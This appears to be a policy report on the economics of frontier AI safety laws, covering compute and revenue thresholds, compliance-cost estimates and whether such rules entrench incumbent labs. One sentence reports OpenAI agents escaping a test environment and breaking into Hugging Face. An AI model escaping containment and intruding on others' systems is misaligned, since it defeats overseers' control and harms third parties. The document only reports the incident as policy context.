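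Other recent research finds more harm to small and young firms. Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023), the source of the estimate cited in the Cato Institute's column, used machine learning to extract compliance costs from the documents behind every significant federal rule from 1970 to 2018. When these costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in the *Journal of Finance*, studied companies regulated by several agencies on the same subject. The overlap hurt small firms more, because working out what each agency requires is largely a fixed cost. A developer facing different AI laws in several states could have the same difficulty.

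In the OECD paper *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026) estimated that American employers spent 4.2 percent of wages on compliance tasks in 2024, up from 4.0 percent in 2012. Comparing states over time, they associated this increase with a 0.4 percentage point fall in young firms' share of employment and a 0.5 percent loss of productivity. Those are large changes for an increase of only 0.2 percent of wages. Either compliance does far more harm than its direct cost, or states where compliance spending grew faster also differed in other ways.

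The best-known result on the other side comes from *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018). New business locations fell from 13.7 percent of all American business locations in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession, while the volume of federal regulation grew. To test whether regulation caused the decline, Goldschlag and Tabarrok used RegData, a database that counts restrictive words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules and estimates which industries each passage affects. They found no significant relationship between regulation and business formation, which had declined in lightly regulated industries as well as heavily regulated ones. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects and for rules that reach an industry through its suppliers. RegData comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market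 institute at Tabarrok's own university, so a bias in favor of regulation is unlikely to explain the result.

They also explain why some rules might help new firms. If diners know that an inspector has checked every restaurant's kitchen, they may be more willing to try a restaurant they have never heard of.

But counting words is a crude way to measure cost. One sentence requiring a clinical trial can cost firms more than a hundred pages about paperwork. An industry's total can also hide changes within it, because large firms may gain what small ones lose, as Singla found. And Goldschlag and Tabarrok asked whether federal rules as a whole explain a national trend. Their answer makes it hard to argue that regulation in general kills off new companies, but it is compatible with Thomas's finding that one very expensive kind of regulation did a lot of damage in one industry.

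### Firms that stop at 49 employees

Lawmakers often exempt small firms to protect them from fixed costs, which helps those firms but also gives them a reason not to grow. In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm's new duties include setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sending the government detailed monthly reports.

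Suppose a firm with 49 employees would earn an extra €20,000 a year by growing to 55, but the new duties would cost it €30,000. It will stay at 49. A firm that could earn an extra €500,000 by growing to 200 will pay the €30,000 and grow. So there should be a cluster of firms just below the size at which the duties begin and a gap just above it, with the usual range of sizes further up.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applies this reasoning in a model of the whole economy. A manager of a given ability employs n workers at wage w. With up to 49 workers, the firm's profit is its revenue minus wn. Above that, it is revenue minus τwn and a fixed cost, where τ − 1 works like a tax on every worker. The fixed cost creates a cluster of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but the cost per worker also makes all the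 larger firms smaller than they would have been. In one illustration, with a 1 percent tax per worker and a fixed cost equal to 7 percent of one worker's wage, no firm has between 50 and 59 employees.

Garicano and colleagues examined French tax records for 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp peak in the number of firms with 49 employees, and fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor and reduced French GDP by 3.4 percent, or by 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and large firms also lost, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without following the rules. In this case a size exemption worked against incumbents, but it also discouraged the most promising small firms from growing large.

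Some of the clustering may exist only in the headcounts that firms report. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from social security records of individual workers. In those records, both the peak at 49 employees and the shortage of firms above it disappeared. They concluded that many employers had misreported their size. A summary from the French research institute IPP, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees in order to circumvent the law*, explains that this was easy because the legal headcount is complicated to calculate, outsiders can't see it, and the penalty for getting it wrong seems to be low.

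Garicano and colleagues had also tried a second set of employment records. They still saw a drop at 50, though a less clear one, and their cost estimates held up. The two groups therefore disagree about how much growth France lost. But if misreporting explains most of the peak, the law did less economic damage than the 3.4 percent estimate implies and protected fewer workers than lawmakers intended. Developers could similarly misreport their training compute if an AI rule relied on their own figures.

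American finance has similar thresholds, based on a bank's assets. In a policy paper for the ICLE (2026), a research center often skeptical of regulation, the law professor Todd Zywicki argues that these thresholds create "compliance cliffs" with little connection to risk. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends withdrawing small firms' relief more gradually as they grow. If duties costing €30,000 took effect in ten steps between 50 and 150 employees, the firm in the earlier example could expand to 55 employees for €3,000 and keep most of its €20,000. But some firms large enough to cause serious harm would, for a while, have only some of the duties.

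## Which AI developers the rules cover

The 1906 meat law applied to almost every packer who shipped across state lines, including the smallest plants. The main American AI laws apply their full duties only to companies with both a very large model and large revenues. Incumbents like OpenAI and Google bear the direct cost and small startups pay nothing, which looks like the reverse of the meatpacking problem. But a challenger may become subject to the full duties as it grows to compete with the incumbents, and fixed thresholds can come to cover a different part of the industry as training gets cheaper.

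### The thresholds in December 2026

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which, according to the National Law Review, means anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (each roughly one addition or multiplication). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

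Frontier developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must still publish a report on each frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and restrictions, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

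New York's RAISE Act will use the same two thresholds when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The original version counted a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as a transparency measure.

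The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Act has no revenue test. The EU's code of practice lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, but they still have to assess and reduce the risks of their models.

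| Rule | Training compute | Second test | Terms for smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million, for full duties | Release and incident reports, no safety framework |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million, for full duties | Release reports, no published safety protocol |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | Simpler ways to comply |
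| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations | Training compute costing at least $100 million | No duties for models below either line |

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). That is above the European threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

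Labs seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, so any current list of covered developers is partly guesswork. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI have probably all trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and all should exceed the revenue threshold. France's Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are more likely to avoid the full American duties, though their largest recent models may exceed the European compute threshold.

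The revenue test is stricter for challengers with income from other businesses than for startups with little revenue. Meta's advertising income makes it a large developer however little it earns from AI. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had raised $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, could train a very large model and still have only the lighter duties. This helps new competitors, but a well-funded lab can build something dangerous before it has any customers.

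### Crossing the line

A growing American challenger becomes subject to the lighter duties when its training compute passes 10^26 operations, and to the full set in the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

Crossing the revenue threshold probably adds a cost that is small relative to a company's revenue. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, compared with 25 percent for a startup earning $20 million if the law applied to it. A company earning $490 million would be unlikely to turn away a $50 million customer to avoid a $5 million cost, so it has much less reason to stop growing than a French firm had at 49 employees.

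The $500 million figure came out of bargaining. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that SB 53's sponsors raised it from $100 million to answer opponents, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. In this case the pressure made the law lighter for mid-sized developers, which is hard to square with a simple story of incumbents writing rules against them. (Incumbents also benefited from losing the audits.)

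Developers can reduce compute more easily than revenue. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 percent with very little loss of capability. If companies cluster anywhere, it will probably be just below the compute threshold.

Developers might also stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations by leaving some compute out of the total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train its final model and 2 × 10^25 on branches it discarded. Its total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the discarded work counts and 9 × 10^25 if it doesn't. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that excluding discarded branches and repeated calculations would let developers hide large parts of their work from regulators. It also recommends counting the compute used for a "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one.

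In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect that under strict counting, regulators who suspect gaming would start auditing training practices, which would burden companies without making anyone safer. States could also count differently, so that a model was above the threshold in one and below it in another. An incumbent can more easily afford lawyers to sort this out than a challenger can.

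### Customers, investors and fine-tuning

Most small AI companies build on other developers' models. New York does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So a startup selling a legal assistant built on Claude has no duties under New York's act.

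It is less clear whether the rules cover developers who fine-tune, or further train, an existing model. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run plus any further training by the developer. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is over the threshold, though the startup paid for less than a fifth of the compute. *Practical Principles* would exclude openly available resources from the count, which would leave the startup at 2 × 10^25. The European Commission's guidance generally treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which few startups would do with a frontier model.

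New York's first version of the RAISE Act could have applied to much smaller companies. According to JD Supra, it covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition uses the 10^26 figure instead.

Customers can pass legal duties on to a developer even when the law exempts it. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required many businesses using AI to write impact assessments for decisions about things like jobs, loans and insurance. A bank would have had to answer technical questions about a model it didn't build, and would presumably have asked the supplier. A small supplier would then face much of the cost of a law aimed at its customers. Customers can also switch to a bigger supplier, as some websites did when they dropped small vendors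 after Europe's privacy law.

Investors could have a similar influence by demanding evidence of compliance before they fund a training run that would exceed the threshold. An acquisition can change a startup's duties more directly. The California Legislature defines an affiliate by control, so a startup can take money from a large technology company and keep its lighter duties as long as that company doesn't control it. If the company buys the startup, their revenues count together.

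These channels are plausible, but there has been little time to observe them because SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. For now, they are reasons to look beyond the list of covered companies, but only weak evidence that small developers are suffering.

### How a fixed line drifts

If the price of computing falls, much smaller companies will be able to reach the statute's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If the price of computing halves every three years, the same run will cost about $35 million after six years.

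Critics of SB 1047 made this objection in 2024, and its sponsors responded by adding the $100 million cost test. In the example above, the two tests together would cover the run today but not in six years. SB 53's revenue threshold similarly protects small developers from the full duties, but those that cross 10^26 operations still have to file the reports. The EU has no second test, and a run at its compute threshold costs only $14 million at the same prices, so drift is a more immediate problem there.

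Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A powerful new model can then fall below the American threshold. Over time, the same law can therefore cover more small developers with unremarkable models and fewer of the models that worried legislators.

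California made the threshold slow to update. SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise the definition by regulation every year. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general power over the definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the final law lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must weigh, including whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

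Legislators could also decide to cover all developers. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that went further. The state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Taken literally, that would put small developers in the position of the small interstate packers after 1906. The proposal is not law, and a legislature could still add exemptions for small firms, though it could also remove them later.

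### What Anthropic's compute figures mean for the 10^26 line

The American threshold assumes that frontier models use more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed evidence against this assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. Public estimates of their compute had usually been too high.

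The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So Anthropic isn't getting below the threshold by leaving out those later stages, which SB 53 also counts. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guessed in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well be above 10^26 and several of its Opus models below, which is consistent with Kaplan's word "most".

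Some duties in SB 53 apply to the developer and others to particular models. Take a company with $5 billion in revenue that releases three models, trained with 4 × 10^25, 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. The largest makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework. But the framework and the release and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. The company has no duty to publish a report on either of the smaller models, even if one of them is the best in the world at hacking. If the company had never started the largest training run, it would not be a frontier developer, despite its revenue.

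If Nesov is right, Anthropic is covered as a company, but most of its 2026 releases fall outside the duties that apply to individual models. Anthropic may publish safety reports on those models anyway, so the gap matters more for a lab that would rather not publish them. The gap is much smaller in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 operations rather than 10^26.

The disclosure also implies that a compute threshold can burden a company that is behind more than one that is ahead. Suppose Anthropic can reach a certain capability with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a challenger with less efficient methods needs twice as many. Only the challenger's model would cross the threshold, even though the two models are equally capable. The challenger would get the lighter terms if it earned less than $500 million, but a technology giant trying to catch up would not. However, an efficient startup could now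 reach the frontier without any duties under SB 53, which would make entry easier but weaken oversight.

Compute thresholds made more sense when bigger training runs reliably produced the best models. Caputo (2025) explains that they appealed because governments could anticipate large runs, roughly predict their results, and keep the burden on big companies that could bear it. Caputo also warns that this depended on progress continuing to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Replacing compute with another measure of pretraining wouldn't fix this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what they can do in science and coding.

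Even a correct threshold wouldn't bring every worrying event under the law. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Covering the company instead of the model

A year and a half before Kaplan's disclosure, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed a way around much of this. Ball was a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They argue that frontier rules should apply to a large developer as a company, whatever the size of its individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans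 to in the current one. They offer the number only as an illustration.

Part of their case is that training compute was already failing as a proxy for capability. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Letting such models reason for longer improves their answers without adding to their training compute.

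If the law covered developers based directly on their models' dangerous abilities, they would have a reason not to look for those abilities, because discovering that a model could help build a biological weapon would bring the company under the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a lab's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own powerful models. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Banking and insurance laws often regulate the firm for similar reasons, since a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

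For the incumbents, a company test would close the gap that Kaplan revealed. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that went to serving customers, but Anthropic would still far exceed a $1 billion threshold for research spending, even if every Claude model stayed below 10^26. A spending test would also cover a rich lab with no sales. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists other size tests, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 employees working on AI.

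One objection is that companies would split their research among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are near the frontier that such a split would be noticed. This seems right for corporate structure but is less convincing for the sample text's "plans to spend", since plans are easy to revise and hard for outsiders to check.

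They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but You's figures cast some doubt on that. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so a $1 billion threshold that counted only computing would not have covered it. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending $1 billion about every nine days. A challenger whose spending grew fourfold a year would go from $250 million to $1 billion in twelve months.

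The reach of a spending threshold also changes over time, but with less harm to competition. A company that has just crossed a $1 billion threshold already has such large fixed costs that, in the Cournot model, another $10 million in compliance costs would rarely reduce the number of firms in the market by even one. The same may not hold for a compute threshold, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

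A harder objection is that small developers can be dangerous too. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders would miss the small developers who build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. A separate company test might work for a while if only a manageable number of firms could build such models. After that, governments might consider strict limits on who can possess or use the models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks, which would help no matter whose model was used in the attack and wouldn't require small labs to file anything.

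## What the safety duties cost

The duties in American frontier AI laws mostly take up staff time, and a developer with a thousand customers needs nearly as much of it as one with a hundred million. New York's amended RAISE Act (State Senate bill *S. 8828*) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer chooses its own tests and level of security. But the state can penalize a developer for not following its framework, so the cost depends partly on how much the developer promises.

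### Seven duties

| Duty | What the cost grows with | Best published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mostly fixed | About €360,000, including documentation |
| Model reports | Number of models | No separate estimate |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Number of models and their size | €360,000 to €640,000 per model |
| Incident reports | Mostly fixed, plus a little for each incident | None, but 333 hours a year for a similar federal reporting rule |
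| Whistleblower protection | Mostly fixed, rising with staff | None |
| Securing model weights | Mostly fixed, rising with staff and data centers | None |
| Outside audits | Number of years or models | €100,000 to €410,000 per model for outside tests |

The euro figures come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than European negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to find them affordable. But some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, raise the estimates, and it priced the toughest draft then being negotiated. It assumed that five extra employees would spend three months testing a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. It also assumed that outside experts would charge $3,000 a day and would usually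 have to evaluate the largest models twice because the models would fail the first time.

Compliance costs rise much more slowly than the investment in a model. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations multiplies the investment by 33, to about €2 billion, but raises the compliance cost only from €0.8 million to €1.4 million. Compliance therefore falls from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent. Critics worry about this heavier relative burden on smaller models, though even 1.34 percent is small.

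The figure for the framework is the least reliable. The Future Society adapted it from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which covered high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats more alarming claims that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. But the 17 percent estimate also dates from 2021, before lawmakers drafted the duties for general-purpose models. For a $1 billion training program, it would imply a compliance bill of $170 million, far more than any estimate of the staff required would imply.

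American legislators have published even less about developers' costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates the bill's cost to the state, including about $2 million a year for eight Justice Department staff, but not its cost to developers. New York doesn't seem to have published an estimate for developers either.

The closest official figure is for a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and answered questions about their security and safety tests. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across the zero to 15 companies covered. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divides the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. With five companies, it would be 1,000 each. Three industry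 groups called the total far too low, and the head of a crypto payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. By comparison, 333 hours of a lawyer's time costs about $34,000 at the wage California's economists use.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) had several chatbots read an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act, which still required outside audits, and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $100 to $400 an hour, the first year would cost about $110,000 to $1.1 million. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence (Rinehart calls an earlier set "heroic"), but these are in the same range as the other estimates.

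Model reports are probably the cheapest duty, because New York accepts a system card, the technical document that leading labs already publish with a new model. Incident reports should be rare. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), stolen model weights count as an incident in California only if the theft leads to death or injury. Most of the expense of incident reporting is in watching for incidents and keeping someone on call. Companies must also set up confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise safety concerns, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, but a large company probably has something similar already.

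Audits have no market price yet. When California was considering yearly audits, the bill delayed them to let a "nascent industry of AI auditors" grow, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*. The Future Society's figures for outside tests are only a loose guide to audit prices, because testing a model differs from checking whether a company follows its own procedures.

New York also charges large developers for the office that regulates them. California does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act requires developers to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $2 million a year and covers five developers. Equal shares would be $400,000 each. If the shares were proportional to revenue, a challenger with 1 percent of the group's revenue would pay $20,000.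 Charging by revenue would work more like the fee per animal that the packers fought in 1906.

### What it costs to build and run a frontier model

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the training program for a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to between $1 billion and $3 billion by late 2027. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. These estimates may be too high. Kaplan disclosed that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and they may have overestimated the cost too. Earlier forecasts have also been too high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 report that Amodei expected models trained that year to cost around $1 billion, and that the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation.

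The choice of which costs to count matters even more. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Epoch estimated the cost of the training run alone at $41 million. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than $100 million. The Future Society's estimate was €457 million because it included the full price of the chips and a year of salaries. It estimated GPT-4's compliance costs at about €1 million, which is 0.2 percent of its own total, 1 percent of OpenAI's figure and nearly 3 percent of Epoch's.

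A company also has to pay for research, failed experiments and serving its customers. Anthropic has recently spent almost $10 billion a quarter, many times the cost of training any one model. A challenger doesn't need to spend that much, but it needs far more than the cost of a single training run.

### Three developers

To compare compliance with the cost of competing, consider three imaginary developers:

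- An incumbent lab spends $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, and releases six models.
- A well-funded challenger spends $1 billion and releases two.
- A small open-weight developer spends $10 million and releases one. (DeepSeek reported a little over $5 million for the final training run of V3, and this developer spends about as much again on staff and experiments.)

Each developer pays $1.2 million a year in fixed costs, plus $1.1 million for each model. The fixed costs are about $0.4 million for documentation and a quality system, which is the Future Society's figure, and $0.8 million for reporting, the top of the industry estimates for the federal rule. The $1.1 million covers testing and outside evaluation, and is the Future Society's estimate for a model at 10^26 operations.

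| | Incumbent lab | Challenger | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $40 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Compliance bill | $7.8 million | $3.4 million | $2.3 million |
| Bill as a share of spending | 0.02% | 0.34% | 23% |
| If the bill is a quarter as large | 0.005% | 0.09% | 6% |
| If the bill is ten times as large | 0.2% | 3.4% | 230% |
| If spending is half as large | 0.04% | 0.68% | 46% |
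| If strict security adds $100 million | 0.27% | 10% | 1,023% |

The tenfold increase is based on the 1996 meat safety rule. The government's cost forecast for that rule was about a tenth of what Ollinger and Mueller later estimated for beef. Even after that increase, a challenger with $1 billion would be unlikely to give up because of a cost equal to 3.4 percent of that sum.

For a small developer, a bill of $2.3 million could easily stop a $10 million project. ITIF, a technology think tank, warned that even the proposed federal reporting rule could weigh disproportionately on open-source projects. At present the American laws would cost this developer nothing, because a model that cheap is normally well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If legislators extended the same duties to everyone, the bill would equal 23 percent of the project's budget.

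### Costs missing from the estimate

Security could change the result most. Describing security practices in a framework costs little, but defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service might require separate hardware, tight limits on staff access and slower research. No reliable public estimate of this cost exists, and the $100 million in the table is an assumption. If it is about right, security would cost the challenger roughly thirty times as much as all its other duties. A challenger that rents computing might share some of the expense with its cloud provider. An open-weight developer has nothing left to protect once it releases the weights, but a rule that all powerful models stay secret would ban its business.

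New York's act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but a company's total legal liability has no fixed limit. Although the act gives private citizens no new right to sue, it leaves other laws in place, so victims of an AI disaster could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. If a challenger has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, the average cost is $10 million a year, about three times its compliance bill. Such a judgment would probably bankrupt the challenger, while an incumbent might survive it. Most of this risk would exist without any safety law. A law adds to it mainly by giving the victims' lawyers a published framework to compare with what the company did.

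Differences between state laws also add work. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York 72 hours, and that only New York requires developers to register. If ten more states each added $500,000 in fixed costs, the challenger's bill would rise from $3.4 million to $8.4 million, or 0.84 percent of its spending. The incumbent's bill would still be about 0.03 percent of its spending. States can limit the duplication by aligning their laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes how New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. California can also accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least about as strict as its own.

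Falling training costs may matter more in the long run. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. If a level costs $1 billion to reach today, it would cost $125 million in two years, and the same $3.4 million compliance bill would rise from 0.34 to 2.7 percent of the training cost. In four years it would be 22 percent. But if costs at the frontier keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a developer spending $1 billion now would need about $12 billion in two years, and the bill would shrink to 0.03 percent. A fixed compliance cost therefore becomes trivial for the leading companies but serious for those copying them cheaply, unless the coverage threshold exempts the copiers.

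### Templates, shared tests and automation

Compliance could cost less than the table suggests, partly because labs already do some of what the laws require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the European code with the existing commitments and practices of leading AI companies. A law requiring a test adds almost nothing to the costs of a company that already runs it.

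But this saving goes mainly to incumbents. New York's legislators noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice before requiring them by law. If three quarters of the work is routine for the incumbent and all of it is new to the challenger, the incumbent's extra cost is 0.005 percent of its spending and the challenger's is still 0.34 percent. A law could plausibly raise rivals' costs this way, even if the amounts are too small to drive a rival out.

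Templates help challengers more, because they replace legal advice that each company would otherwise buy separately. The European Commission promises companies that sign its code of practice a "reduced administrative burden", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Shared tests can also help challengers. Designing a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes scarce experts, but running it on another model is much cheaper. However, the designers may refuse to share a test if the questions themselves are dangerous.

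AI could also do much of the compliance work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance, because AI systems are changing too quickly for human experts to keep up. Current models seem well suited to drafting reports, running standard tests and tracking deadlines in several states. If automation halved the small developer's bill, it would fall from 23 to about 12 percent of its spending, which would help but still leave a heavy burden. Automation would do less to reduce the cost of secure hardware or a lawsuit.

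### Concentration without safety rules

Only a few companies lead frontier AI development, and safety laws did not cause that. When Goldstein and Salib published their essay in 2026, they counted roughly four leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. SB 53 had only just taken effect, and New York's law had not yet done so. So if there are still four leaders a few years from now, that would not be evidence of entrenchment.

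The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company could supply more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as a company gains users. Those users also provide data that can improve the next model. A commentary on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a handful of firms control the chips and data, and that business customers complain about the cost of switching. It says safety rules written with the incumbents' help also protect them from competitors.

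Goldstein and Salib disagree that the market tends toward monopoly. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of serving users at around $5 billion, compared with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. A market that large can pay for several companies' training runs. They also think user data matters less now that labs improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. Customers may also keep paying for more than one model because each is better at different things. Prices support their view that competition is strong. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5.

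But their comparison with revenue is too generous. They acknowledge that frontier companies lose money but attribute the losses mainly to research and growth. A company that stopped paying for research would soon fall behind, so research is part of the fixed cost of competing. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had more money and had invented the architecture behind modern language models. But entry was much cheaper then. The training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost about $2 million. xAI, founded in 2023, is a better example of recent entry, and one of the world's richest people backed it.

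Rising training costs could reduce the number of leading firms even without regulation. In the entry model, if fixed costs grew 3.5-fold and demand stayed the same, a market that could just support four firms would support only one. The challenger's 0.34 percent compliance cost would push out the fourth firm only if that firm was already barely breaking even. But demand for AI has grown very quickly, which makes room for more firms.

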